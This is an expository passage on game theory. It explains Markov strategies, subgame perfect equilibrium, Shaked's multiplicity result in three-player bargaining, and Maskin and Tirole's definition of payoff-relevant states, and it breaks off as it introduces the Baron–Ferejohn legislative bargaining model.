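# Markov strategies and behaviour off the equilibrium path in bargaining and voting games

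## What does an equilibrium say about moves that are never made?

A dynamic game is a mathematical model of people who act one after another and can see at least some of what happened before they act, as when two people haggle over a price or a legislature takes up one bill after another. Economists and political scientists predict behaviour in such games by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own plan. The plans must cover every situation the rules allow, including the many that never arise when everyone does as planned. The unused parts of the plans matter because a player considering a different move has to ask what the others would do next, and those parts specify it.

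A Markov strategy, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, is a plan that responds only to those features of the past that still affect what the players can do or what they want from the rest of the game. Researchers who study bargaining and voting commonly assume that players use such strategies. In some games, this assumption narrows the theory's prediction from every possible outcome to exactly one. Dividing a fixed sum among three people is a standard example, and working through it takes little more than arithmetic.

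### Complete plans and empty threats

The shortest version of the problem is an exercise that Rubinstein (2004) set for law and philosophy students in *Problem Set 9*. Three players must agree on how to divide one unit of money. Player 1 proposes a division, which player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 accepts, player 3 then accepts or refuses. If either refuses, all three get nothing. Three numbers in brackets stand for a division, so (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives 0.5 to player 1, 0.3 to player 2 and 0.2 to player 3.

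The history at any point in a game is the record of all moves made before that point. A player's strategy specifies a move after every history at which that player has to act. Player 1 acts once here, so a strategy for player 1 is a single proposal. Player 2's strategy must include a response to each of the infinitely many proposals player 1 could make, although player 1 will make only one.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of the exercise, player 1 proposes equal thirds, and players 2 and 3 plan to accept a third or more and refuse anything less. Player 1 cannot gain by asking for more, because player 2 or 3 would refuse. The same reasoning supports (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), or any other division, with suitably adjusted plans to refuse, so Nash equilibrium excludes no division. The planned refusals belong to off-path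 histories, which have probability zero if everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. Planning to refuse therefore does not lower a player's payoff, even if actually refusing would.

Suppose the occasion did come, and player 1 proposed (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Once player 2 has accepted, player 3 must choose between 0.1 and nothing, and would surely take the 0.1. The plan to refuse was an empty threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, share the economist Thomas Schelling's scepticism about such commitments: an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless its maker would want to carry it out when the time came. Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a definition. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after every history, including the off-path ones. (A subgame is whatever remains of the game from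 some history onward.)

Under the stricter definition, subgame perfection, the exercise has only one equilibrium outcome, in which player 1 keeps the whole unit. Player 3 will accept any positive amount, and player 2, who can foresee this, will too. The responders are indifferent to an offer of exactly zero, but in equilibrium they accept it. If they refused zero but accepted any positive amount, player 1 would have no best proposal, because player 1 could always offer a smaller positive amount.

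### Three people and no deadline

Real negotiations seldom end with the first refusal, so we now let the game continue after one. If either responder refuses player 1's proposal, player 2 makes the next proposal one period later. Player 3 proposes after player 2, then player 1 again, and the rotation continues until all three players agree to a proposal.

Players must lose something by waiting, or nobody would have a reason to settle. The discount factor δ represents this loss. It is the value today of one unit received next period, a number between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.9, a unit received next period is worth 0.9 now, and a unit received in two periods is worth 0.81. Binmore and colleagues also describe another reading of δ, in which the players do not mind waiting but each refusal carries a probability of 1 − δ that talks break down for good, and the algebra is essentially the same.

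A player's continuation value is what the player expects to get from the rest of the game if the current proposal fails. A responder should accept an offer worth more than the discounted continuation value and refuse one worth less.

Suppose that each player makes the same kind of proposal whenever their turn comes, regardless of what has happened before. Game theorists call such behaviour stationary. Let *a* be the share that a proposer keeps, *b* the share that goes to the player who would propose next, and *c* the share of the player who would propose after that. The player next in line can refuse, become the proposer in the following period and keep *a*, which is worth δ*a* today. A proposer who wants agreement has to match that and has no reason to exceed it, so *b* = δ*a*. The third player, by refusing, would be next in line one period later and would receive *b*, so *c* = δ*b* = δ²*a*.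 The shares add up to one:

*a*(1 + δ + δ²) = 1.

With δ = 0.9 the bracket equals 2.71. Player 1 keeps 0.369, player 2 gets 0.332 and player 3 gets 0.299, and agreement is immediate. Kultti and Vartiainen (2009), in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space*, state the rule behind these shares for any number of players. Each responder receives what they would get as proposer, discounted once for each period they would wait to propose. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first shrinks toward zero. At δ = 0.99 the shares are 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330.

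We still have to check that this is subgame perfect. Doing so directly would mean comparing each player's strategy with every alternative strategy after every history, and there are infinitely many of both. The one-shot deviation principle, a theorem that Yildiz states as a test in the lecture slides *Single deviation-principle*, shortens the work. For each point at which a player moves, we ask whether a different choice there would raise that player's payoff from then on, holding fixed the other players' strategies and the player's own choices everywhere else. If the answer is no at every point, the strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

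The test works in games that are continuous at infinity, meaning that "events in the distant future are relatively unimportant" (Manea 2016, *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*). More exactly, the largest possible difference in a player's payoffs between two complete plays that agree up to period *t* must shrink to zero as *t* grows. In the bargaining game, this difference is at most δ<sup>*t*</sup>, which is about 0.005 when δ = 0.9 and *t* = 50.

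The principle can be proved by contradiction, working back from the last departure. Suppose some series of departures from the plan raised a player's payoff by 0.02. Departures from period 50 onward can account for at most 0.005 of this, so the player could drop them and still gain. This leaves finitely many periods with departures. In the last of them, the player departs once and then returns to the plan. The test covers this case, so the departure does not help and the player can drop it too. Repeating this step removes every departure but still leaves a gain, which is a contradiction because a player who never departs gains nothing.

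The test is short in the stationary equilibrium. If player 1 offers player 2 less than 0.332, player 2 refuses, and player 1 becomes third in line and gets 0.299 next period. That is worth 0.269 now, less than player 1's equilibrium share of 0.369. Offering either responder more than necessary only reduces player 1's share. Refusing is worth 0.9 × 0.369 = 0.332 to player 2 and 0.9 × 0.332 = 0.299 to player 3, and each accepts exactly when the offer is at least that much. The same calculations apply at every later turn, with the players' roles rotated.

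These shares are nearly equal partly because all three players draw on a single fund. Kultti and Vartiainen consider a case in which players 1 and 2 divide one unit between them, while player 3 can enjoy a separate unit that nobody else wants but still has a turn in the rotation. If player 2 refuses player 1's offer, player 2 proposes next, but if player 1 refuses player 2's offer, player 1 must wait through player 3's turn before proposing. In the stationary equilibrium, player 1 keeps 0.369 at δ = 0.9 and player 2 gets 0.631. The gap persists as δ approaches 1, with the shares tending to one third and two thirds. Stationarity therefore yields a definite prediction, but that prediction can depend on details of the seating order that look irrelevant.

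### Any division at all

The stationary equilibrium is subgame perfect, but so are many others. In the 1980s Avner Shaked found that if δ is at least 1/2, every division of the unit among the three players is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium with immediate agreement. Polanski and Lazarova, in *Dynamic Multilateral Markets*, credit Shaked with first pointing out this multiplicity and Sutton (1986) with reporting it, in the survey *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*. María Herrero's 1985 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics addressed the same problem, and Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, credits Herrero with proving that the stationary equilibrium is the only one in stationary strategies. Many readers know Shaked's result from Osborne and Rubinstein's 1990 textbook, *Bargaining and markets*.

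The construction, as Binmore and colleagues present it, relies on all three players expecting the same division at any moment. At the start they expect the target, the division that the equilibrium is meant to produce. The other three possible expectations are that player 1, player 2 or player 3 will get everything. The strategies follow three rules.

- Whoever has the turn proposes the division that everybody currently expects.
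- A responder accepts a proposal if it gives them at least δ times their share in the expected division, and otherwise refuses.
- If a proposer claims more than their own share in the expected division, the expectation changes at once, before anyone responds. Everybody now expects the whole unit to go to a responder whose share in the proposal is below one half. If both responders' shares are below one half, the lower-numbered of the two becomes the beneficiary.

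There is always a responder who fits the last rule. A proposer who claims more than the expected share claims more than zero. That leaves less than one unit for the two responders, so at least one of them is offered less than half a unit.

The target that looks hardest to support is one that gives the first proposer nothing, such as (0, 0.5, 0.5) with δ = 0.9. On the equilibrium path, player 1 proposes this division, and players 2 and 3 accept because 0.5 next period is worth only 0.45 now. Why would player 1 propose it?

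Suppose that player 1 deviates and proposes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), claiming 0.2 when expected to claim nothing. Player 3 is the responder offered less than half, so everyone now expects the whole unit to go to player 3 next period. Player 3 refuses the proposal, because accepting brings 0.2 today, while refusing brings one unit next period, which is worth 0.9 today. Player 2 might have liked the 0.6, but unanimity also requires player 3's consent. Player 1 therefore earns nothing by deviating, the same as from making the expected proposal.

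The step most open to doubt comes in the next period, when the plan requires player 2 to propose (0, 0, 1), giving everything to player 3, with no obvious motive for doing so. Suppose player 2 proposes (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) instead. Player 2 was expected to claim nothing, so the claim of 0.4 shifts the expectation in favour of player 1, the lower-numbered of the two responders offered less than half. Player 1 rejects 0.3 in order to receive the whole unit one period later. Player 3 proposes next and must give everything to player 1, for the same reason that player 2 should have given everything to player 3. Any other positive claim by player 2 also fails, because it leaves a responder with less than half who can expect the whole unit by refusing. Player 2 gets zero whatever the proposal, so giving the unit away is as good as any alternative.

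Two smaller checks complete the test. First, when player 2 proposes (0, 0, 1), player 1 has to consent to receiving nothing. If player 1 refused, the expectation would not change, player 3 would propose the same division a period later, and player 1 would still get nothing. Second, a proposer may alter the division between the other two players without claiming more for themselves. If player 1 opens with (0, 0.7, 0.3), the expectation does not change. Player 3 refuses 0.3, because half a unit next period is worth 0.45, and the players return to the target, so player 1 gains nothing.

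This construction relies heavily on indifference. Player 1 proposes zero for themselves only because nothing better is available, and player 2 rewards player 3 only because player 2 has nothing to lose. A small change removes this reliance for every target that gives each player at least 0.05. The beneficiary of a changed expectation now receives 0.9 instead of the whole unit, and the other two keep 0.05 each. Player 2, who must carry out the reward, gets 0.05 at once by doing so. Claiming more would provoke a refusal and give player 2 0.05 one period later, worth only 0.045 today, so carrying out the reward is strictly better. The beneficiary still has a strong incentive to refuse the offer on the table, which gives them less than half, because 0.9 next period is worth 0.81 today.

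The threshold is 1/2 because a responder must be willing to refuse an offer that is, in the worst case, just short of one half, in return for a reward worth δ. At δ = 0.4 the reward is worth at most 0.4, so player 1 could offer each responder slightly more than that and be certain of keeping nearly 0.2. In general, the first proposer gets at least 1 − 2δ, which is positive only when δ is below 1/2. The construction gets easier with more players. Among *n* players, a greedy proposer always leaves some responder with less than 1/(*n* − 1), so δ need only reach that level, which is 1/4 with five players. Okbay points out that the players need to keep track of only *n* + 1 possible expectations.

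Equilibrium outcomes can also be wasteful. Chatterjee and Sabourian note in *N-Person Bargaining and Strategic Complexity* that agreement can be delayed in equilibria of this game, and such an equilibrium is easy to build with Shaked's device. Suppose the plan is for player 1 to demand the whole unit, the others to refuse, and everyone to agree on equal thirds in the next period. If player 1 opens with any other positive claim, the players switch to expecting an outcome that favours a responder who was offered less than half. Player 1 follows the plan and gets a third one period late, worth 0.3. Offering equal thirds immediately would earn player 1 nothing, because player 2 would refuse in the hope of getting everything. The delay loses a tenth of the unit's value, even though all three players understand the situation perfectly.

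A deadline would remove all of this. With only two proposals allowed, player 2 would keep everything in the final period, so player 1 must concede 0.9 to player 2 and can keep 0.1. With three, the same backward reasoning gives player 1 0.1, player 2 0.09 and player 3 0.81. Every finite number of rounds produces a single subgame perfect outcome, and as the number grows the shares converge to the stationary ones, 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. Shaked's rewards fail under a deadline because the last proposer will not give the unit to somebody else, and each earlier promise relies on a later one. Without a last round, this backward reasoning has no starting point.

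The number of bargainers also matters. Rubinstein showed in 1982 that the two-person game with the same alternating offers has only one subgame perfect equilibrium when the players discount the future.

The construction also fails if the rules change who is penalised for a refusal. *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) examines a game in which, after a refusal, the proposer drops out with probability 1 − δ and gets nothing, while the others carry on. Its motivating case is the formation of a government in Belgium in 2019–2020, when the party with the most votes had the initiative, but the other parties found its programme unpalatable and eventually governed without it. Suppose everyone expects player 2 to propose giving the whole unit to player 1. Shaked's construction requires player 3 to accept a share of zero. But if player 3 refuses, there is a one-in-ten chance (at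 δ = 0.9) that player 2 drops out and leaves player 3 to bargain with player 1 alone. A proposer's payoff in that two-player game is δ/(1 + δ), or 0.474, so refusing is worth about 0.047 to player 3, who will therefore not accept zero. This game still has many subgame perfect equilibria, some with endless disagreement, but each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. Shaked's result evidently needs rules that allow the others to hold a player down to zero.

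### What the stationary equilibrium leaves out

Under the original rules, player 1 gets the largest share in one subgame perfect equilibrium and nothing in another. The two equilibria differ in what the players would do after a proposal that is never made in equilibrium. The players have the same preferences and legal moves in both, and neither equilibrium involves an empty threat. The table shows what follows each of four opening proposals in both equilibria at δ = 0.9.

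| Player 1's opening proposal | Stationary equilibrium | Shaked's equilibrium with target (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Both responders accept | Both responders accept |
| (0.369, 0.332, 0.299) | Both responders accept | Player 2 refuses, then proposes (0, 1, 0) |
| (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) | Both responders accept | Player 2 refuses, then proposes (0, 1, 0) |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Player 3 refuses; player 2 then proposes (0.299, 0.369, 0.332) | Player 3 refuses; player 2 then proposes (0, 0, 1) |

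In the last row, player 3 refuses the same proposal in both equilibria, and player 2 then proposes how to divide a whole unit under unchanged rules. In the stationary equilibrium, player 2 makes the same proposal as after any other refusal. In Shaked's equilibrium, player 2's proposal depends on what player 1 asked for in the previous period and on which responder was offered less. An observer would see neither response, because player 1 never makes the proposal that player 3 would refuse. Data on agreements alone therefore could not show directly which plan player 2 had.

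A Markov strategy forbids that kind of dependence. It may respond to a proposal on the table, but not to one that has failed, because a failed proposal no longer affects anyone's payoff or options. The whole unit is still available, and only whose turn it is matters. Player 2 must therefore make the same proposal after a refusal, whatever player 1 offered. Player 3 then gets no special reward for refusing, so player 3 will accept anything above 0.299, and player 1 has no reason to settle for nothing. The restriction applies to the equilibrium strategies but not to the deviations they are tested against, so no player can gain by deviating from the stationary equilibrium, even with a strategy that depends on the full history of play.

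Binmore and colleagues are unconvinced by the usual argument that stationary strategies are reasonable because they are simple. In their view, a player's strategy includes both a plan of action and what the other players believe that player would do after departing from it. Stationarity keeps those beliefs fixed. In their example, two bargainers have an equilibrium in which player 1 should offer an even split, but player 1 has demanded 60 per cent at every turn so far. Under stationarity, player 2 must still expect an even split in the next offer, however many times player 1 has demanded 60 per cent, and few people negotiate like that. The objection has force, but it does not justify Shaked's equilibria, in which the players revise their expectations in an equally strange way, because a claim of 0.02 leads to the same drastic revision as a claim of 0.9.

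Binmore and colleagues report a 1986 result by Binmore, who required the players' expectations about the future to be continuous. This rules out sudden jumps of the kind that Shaked's third rule produces, but the players may still take the past into account. The outcome is nevertheless the division in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², the same as under stationarity. Memory alone is therefore not enough to support a division like (0, 0.5, 0.5). The players must also be ready to change their expectations completely when somebody demands slightly too much.

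## How does a Markov strategy decide which parts of the past matter?

Game theorists call the part of the past that still matters the state. In the three-player bargaining game, the state includes whose turn it is and any proposal on the table, so a Markov strategy may depend on these but not on a proposal that has failed. The state is less clear in other games, and two researchers who both assume Markov strategies can reach different predictions if they disagree about what it includes. In some models the researcher specifies the state at the outset, and in others the researcher has to work it out from the rules and payoffs.

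### Models with a named state

A fishery is a standard example of a game with a named state. *Recitation 6 Notes* (Gitmez, 2017), from a political economy course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes several fishermen who each choose how much to catch every season. The stock of fish grows by a fixed factor and shrinks by the total catch. Earlier seasons limit what anyone can catch from now on only through the current stock, so a Markov strategy makes a fisherman's catch depend only on that stock. If the stock is 1,000 tonnes, the prescribed catch is the same whether everyone has been careful for ten years or one fisherman took half the fish last season.

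In studies of competition between firms, the state often includes each firm's stock of capital, which is what remains from last year plus new investment. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) surveys many such models. The state can also be a country's constitution, which determines who may make the next decision.

In all these models, the current state determines which actions are available. Today's payoffs depend only on that state and the actions taken, which also determine tomorrow's state, perhaps with some element of chance. Once a player knows the state, the rest of the history adds no information about which actions are possible or what payoffs they can lead to.

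Many games do not come with a defined state. The rules of the bargaining game specify who moves when and the payoffs from each sequence of moves, but they do not define a state. Maskin and Tirole (2001) observed in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* that researchers had mostly decided case by case which variables to include. That is unsatisfactory for an assumption that can change the answer so much. If a researcher counted the entire history as the state, every strategy would be Markov.

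### Deriving the state from the game

Maskin and Tirole decide whether a past event is relevant by asking whether a player would have a reason to care about it if everybody else ignored it. Without that condition the test would be circular, because an event can matter to one player only because another responds to it, which they call "bootstrapping". In Shaked's equilibrium, for example, player 3 has a reason to care about player 1's failed proposal from last period only because player 2 is about to reward a responder whom that proposal treated badly.

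Their definition uses partitions, which sort the histories at a given date into groups so that each history belongs to exactly one. A strategy respects a partition if it prescribes the same behaviour after every history in a group. One partition is coarser than another if it can be formed by merging some of the other's groups. In the finest partition, each history has its own group, so every strategy respects it. In the coarsest, all the histories at a date form a single group, so a strategy that respects it can depend only on the date.

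A partition is consistent if any two histories in the same group meet two conditions:

- The players have the same moves available from then on.
- If all the other players use strategies that respect the partition, then each player ranks their own plans for the rest of the game in the same order after both histories.

The second condition has to hold for every set of strategies that respects the partition, not only for equilibrium strategies.

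At the start of the second period in the bargaining game, after somebody has refused player 1's opening proposal, the possible histories differ only in what player 1 proposed and who refused it. Suppose a partition groups all these histories together and nobody's later behaviour depends on their differences. After any of these histories, player 2 can make the same proposals, the whole unit is still available, and players 1 and 3 will respond in the same way. Any plan therefore earns player 2 the same amount after the failure of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) as after the failure of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The same holds for the other two players, so grouping these histories together is consistent.

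A proposal matters while it is on the table. Suppose player 3 is the last to respond and would get an expected 0.25, in today's terms, by refusing. Player 3 should then refuse an offer of 0.2 and accept an offer of 0.3, so the two offers must be in different groups.

A game usually has many consistent partitions, including the finest one, which gives every history its own group. Maskin and Tirole define the states as the groups in the coarsest consistent partition, the one that makes the fewest distinctions between histories without giving any player a reason to make more. A Markov strategy respects this partition, and a Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy.

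Two different consistent partitions cannot tie for coarsest. If they could, a game would have two rival sets of states and the definition would be of little use. To see why they cannot, take any two consistent partitions, P and Q, and merge them by grouping two histories together whenever a chain of histories connects them, with each neighbouring pair in the chain sharing a group in either P or Q. Now suppose that all players but one respect the merged partition. They make no distinction that P or Q forbids, so they respect P and Q too. Because P and Q are consistent, the remaining player must rank plans in the same order at both histories in each neighbouring pair, and hence at both ends of the chain. The merged partition is therefore consistent. If P and Q differ, it is also coarser than at least one of them, so they cannot both be coarsest. Maskin and Tirole's intuition is that when the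 others ignore more of the past, a player "needs to remember less" too.

Their proof covers games with finitely many possible histories at each date. Bargaining games usually fall outside this class, since a proposer can divide a unit in infinitely many ways. Greinecker (2009), in *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces*, extended the proof to such games using a theorem that Øystein Ore published in 1942. The theorem shows that finite chains are enough even when one merges infinitely many partitions of an infinite set, so the argument above still works.

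Different players may need different partitions. In an example from Maskin and Tirole, player 1 chooses A, B or C, and players 2 and 3 then move at the same time. Player 2 faces the same decision after A as after B, while player 3 faces the same decision after B as after C. Their partitions can differ only because players 2 and 3 have no effect on each other's choices. If they did, any distinction that one of them acted on would also change the other's decision. In most economic models, players who move at the same time do affect each other, so they share one partition.

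### A test for two histories

Searching through all the partitions of a game is seldom practical. Maskin and Tirole therefore provide a test for any two histories, *h* and *h*′, that leave the players with the same available moves. The histories lead to the same state if, for every player *i*,

*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*′, *f*) = α*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*, *f*) + β(*a*<sub>−*i*</sub>) for every *f*.

Here *f* is a complete list of everyone's current and future moves, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is player *i*'s payoff. The number α must be positive, and β may depend on *a*<sub>−*i*</sub>, the other players' current moves, but on nothing else in *f*. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the player's preferences unchanged. So does adding an amount that depends on the others' current moves, because player *i* cannot influence those moves. Passing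 the test is enough to put histories in the same state whenever players who move at the same time can affect each other's decisions. Under some further mild conditions, histories that fail it belong to different states.

In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, two players move simultaneously. Player 1's possible payoffs are 0 and 1 after one history, and 8, 6, −3 and −1 after the other. The table shows one way to arrange these payoffs. Player 2's payoffs are the same after both histories.

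| Player 1's move | First history, player 2 plays Left | First history, player 2 plays Right | Second history, player 2 plays Left | Second history, player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 8 | −3 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

The two halves of the table pass the test, although they look like different games, with α = 2 and with β equal to 6 if player 2 plays Left and −3 if player 2 plays Right. Suppose player 1 thinks that Left has a probability of 0.7. After the first history, Top is worth 0.7 and Bottom 0.3. After the second, Top is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 3 = 4.7 and Bottom 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.9. Top is better in both cases, though the gap doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. After either history, Top is the better choice exactly when player 1 thinks Left is more likely than Right. Player 1 may therefore care a great deal which history occurred but has no reason to act differently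 because of it.

The term β may not depend on the other players' later moves, because player 1 may be able to influence them. Maskin and Tirole show this with a game in which player 2 sees player 1's move before responding, and wants to play Left after Top and Right after Bottom. Player 1's payoff is 2 lower after the second history than after the first if player 2 plays Left, and 1 higher if player 2 plays Right. Suppose Top followed by Left gives player 1 a payoff of 2 after the first history, and Bottom followed by Right gives 1. After the second history the same sequences give 0 and 2, so player 1 should switch from Top to Bottom, and the two histories therefore belong to different states.

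Sometimes the test removes a variable that most modellers would have included. Gitmez considers a consumer who repeatedly divides wealth between spending and saving but gives extra weight to the present, so that the consumer's present and future selves are in effect different players. Each self chooses what fraction of current wealth to spend, and utility in each period is the logarithm of spending. Doubling wealth then adds log 2 to utility in every period, whatever fractions the selves choose. Wealth therefore doesn't change how each self ranks its choices, so it drops out of the state. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each self also multiplies all future utility by 0.7, every self spends 13.7 per cent of current wealth in the only Markov perfect equilibrium. Without the Markov restriction, any pattern of spending is possible, because a later self can punish an earlier one by spending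 everything.

This conclusion depends on describing each choice as a fraction. If the selves chose amounts of money instead, a richer self would have moves that a poorer one lacked, and different levels of wealth would count as different states. Maskin and Tirole say they could remove this dependence by extending their definition to treat relabelled moves as the same, but they leave this out to keep the notation simple.

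All the groups so far contain histories from a single date, so a Markov strategy can still depend on the date. Maskin and Tirole define stationary strategies by allowing histories from different dates to share a group. In the bargaining game, player 2 proposes in period 2 and again in period 5, with the whole unit available both times. Each payoff from period 5 onward is worth δ<sup>3</sup> times the corresponding payoff three periods earlier. At δ = 0.9, the two histories pass the test with α = 0.729, so a stationary strategy has player 2 make the same proposal in both periods. The place in the rotation remains part of the state because it determines who proposes next. If the game had a deadline, the date would matter again, since proposing with one round left is not equivalent to proposing with four left.

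### What disappears along with the irrelevant past

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the restriction to Markov strategies can exclude. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The rounds continue forever, and the players discount the future by δ.

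Past play never changes the actions available in later rounds or the payoffs from them, and the payoffs already earned only add a constant to each player's total. By Maskin and Tirole's test, all histories of the same length therefore lead to the same state, so a Markov strategy can respond to the date but not to anything that either player has done. Defecting today earns one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, and it cannot affect what the other player does tomorrow. In the only Markov perfect equilibrium, both players defect in every round. At δ = 0.9, each earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

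Players who respond to the past can do better. Suppose each plans to cooperate until somebody defects and then to defect forever. Continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Defecting first brings 3 immediately and 1 in every later round, a discounted total of 3 + 9 = 12. The threat is credible because a player who expects permanent defection can do no better than defect too. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, but they are not Markov, since they prescribe cooperation after one history and defection after another although the game ahead is identical. More generally, results known as folk theorems show that if the players are patient enough, history-dependent strategies can sustain nearly any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to.

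The Markov restriction excludes any punishment, reward or social norm that depends on the past alone. A legislator cannot vote against a colleague's bill just because the colleague broke a promise last year. The broken promise can affect the vote only if it changed something that still matters, such as the current law or the money left in the budget.

Under a Markov strategy, play can vary between rounds of a repeated game if a single round has more than one equilibrium. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, note that the Markov equilibria of a repeated game are exactly the sequences of one-round equilibria. For example, two friends who want to spend every Saturday together but disagree about where can go to one friend's favourite place on odd-numbered Saturdays and the other's on even-numbered ones. This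 plan is Markov but not stationary, because it depends on the date.

Players who use Markov strategies can still look ahead. In a model that Gitmez presents, an elite rules under absolutism and can hand power to the middle class by creating a constitutional monarchy. One period later, the middle class would introduce full democracy and keep it. Suppose the elite gets 1 per period under absolutism, 2 under constitutional monarchy and 0 under democracy. With discount factor δ, reform is worth 2 to the elite and permanent absolutism is worth 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.4 absolutism is worth 1.67, so the elite chooses reform. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 10, so the elite refuses, although both sides would prefer a permanent constitutional monarchy to absolutism. A more patient elite gives more weight to its losses under democracy, so patience prevents reform here, even though it makes cooperation possible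 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Markov strategies can also punish past actions when the current state reflects them. Gitmez gives the example of fishermen who agree to leave exactly 137 fish each season and plan to catch everything if they ever find a different number. The plan depends only on the current stock, so it is Markov when the fishermen's choices are quantities of fish. Yet taking even one fish too many changes the stock and triggers the punishment. Random variation in the growth of the stock sometimes makes such plans unworkable, but Gitmez knows of no general rule that it always does.

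*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a less contrived example, in which two firms develop artificial intelligence. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. The state consists of the two capabilities and the threshold. For intermediate levels of risk, there is one Markov perfect equilibrium in which the firms always race and another in which they hold back. In the second, when both firms are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as it rises, but if one moves ahead, the other races to catch up. A Markov strategy can include this response because the lead still affects both firms' profits, whereas a past defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no effect on later payoffs.

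### Principles and conveniences

Maskin and Tirole defend Markov strategies partly as the simplest behaviour "consistent with rationality". A player who made still fewer distinctions would sometimes have to pass up a better plan. Markov behaviour is also self-supporting, in that a player has at least one Markov best response when everyone else plays a Markov strategy. But this is weak support for choosing a Markov equilibrium over other equilibria, because a player whose partner remembers defections has just as good a reason to remember them. Simple plans can also require the rigid beliefs that Binmore and colleagues object to. Maskin and Tirole themselves find bootstrapping interesting and argue only that its opposite deserves equal study.

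Their second principle is that "bygones are bygones". Subgame perfection allows players to treat two identical situations differently. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already objected to this in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They required subgame consistency, which means that players behave the same way in equivalent subgames, however they arrived there.

Harsanyi and Selten's notion of equivalence differs slightly from Maskin and Tirole's. It allows a player's payoffs in one subgame to be a rescaled version of those in the other, but the added constant must be the same whatever anybody does. In the table above, no rescaling with a single added constant can turn the two payoffs 0 and 1 into four different numbers, so Harsanyi and Selten would permit different behaviour after the two histories, while Maskin and Tirole would not. Harsanyi and Selten's notion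 is broader in another respect, because it already treats subgames as equivalent when the moves differ only in their labels.

One reason to doubt the principle is that a past choice may reveal what somebody intends to do next. Suppose two players are about to choose between two meeting places. If they meet at player 1's favourite, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. At player 2's favourite these payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other both get nothing. Before they choose, a coin toss selects one of them, who may take 2 units and end the game. If that player declines, the other might reason that nobody would give up 2 units without expecting 3, and so go to the favourite of the player who declined. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. It makes the meeting place depend on who declined, although that fact no longer affects anyone's payoffs. A Markov strategy cannot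 depend on such a fact, so the players must behave the same way whoever declined.

The third principle is that "minor causes should have minor effects". Shaked's equilibria violate it, since a claim of 0.02 can redirect the whole unit. Markov equilibria can violate it too, as the plan to leave exactly 137 fish shows. Binmore's requirement that expectations change continuously is closer to the principle, because it restricts the size of the reaction. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that their definition sharply separates relevant history, which can affect behaviour, from irrelevant history, which cannot affect it at all. A tiny change in payoffs can move an event from one category to the other, although they prove that in almost all games with finitely many periods some equilibrium stays close to the original Markov one.

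Markov strategies are popular largely because of convenience, more than principle. After ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, there are 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 possible histories, and an unrestricted strategy must prescribe a move after each of them. A Markov strategy needs only one prescription for that date. This simplification matters most to researchers who estimate models from data or simulate them on a computer. Aguirregabiria and colleagues trace the concept's use in studies of industry to two papers that Maskin and Tirole published in 1988 and to later work by Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes. If the other firms' strategies depend only on the state, a firm only has to choose the best action in each state, and economists have standard methods for solving that problem. The restriction also helps researchers isolate the effect of a variable such as capital, because firms cannot respond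 to it merely as a signal to start a price war.

Restricting attention to Markov strategies has limited benefits. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that models of industry typically have several Markov perfect equilibria, which complicates estimation. The model that Ericson and Pakes developed may have no equilibrium unless firms can randomise decisions such as whether to enter a market. Bhaskar and colleagues list simplicity and sharp predictions among the usual arguments for Markov equilibria, but find few principled reasons for the restriction that are based on strategic considerations.

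Maskin and Tirole consider it another advantage that researchers can test the restriction against data. Researchers can in principle check whether past behaviour helps to predict current behaviour once they know the state, but they may not observe the whole state. For example, if demand in a town stays high for years and researchers cannot measure it, last year's investment will help to predict this year's even if every firm follows a Markov strategy.

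## How does majority bargaining change when legislators can punish past proposals and votes?

Most legislatures decide by majority vote, so a member can pass a bill without the support of almost half the others. The bargaining games described so far required everyone to agree. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, replaced unanimity with majority rule, and their model became the standard one for how legislators divide public money among their districts.

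An odd number of members, *n*, have one unit to divide. In each round a lottery picks one member, each with probability 1/*n*, to propose a division. The members then vote on the proposal without amending it, which political scientists call a closed rule. If a majority votes yes, the division takes effect and the game ends. If not, nobody gets anything in that round, and the lottery picks a proposer for the next round, when every payoff is worth δ times as much.

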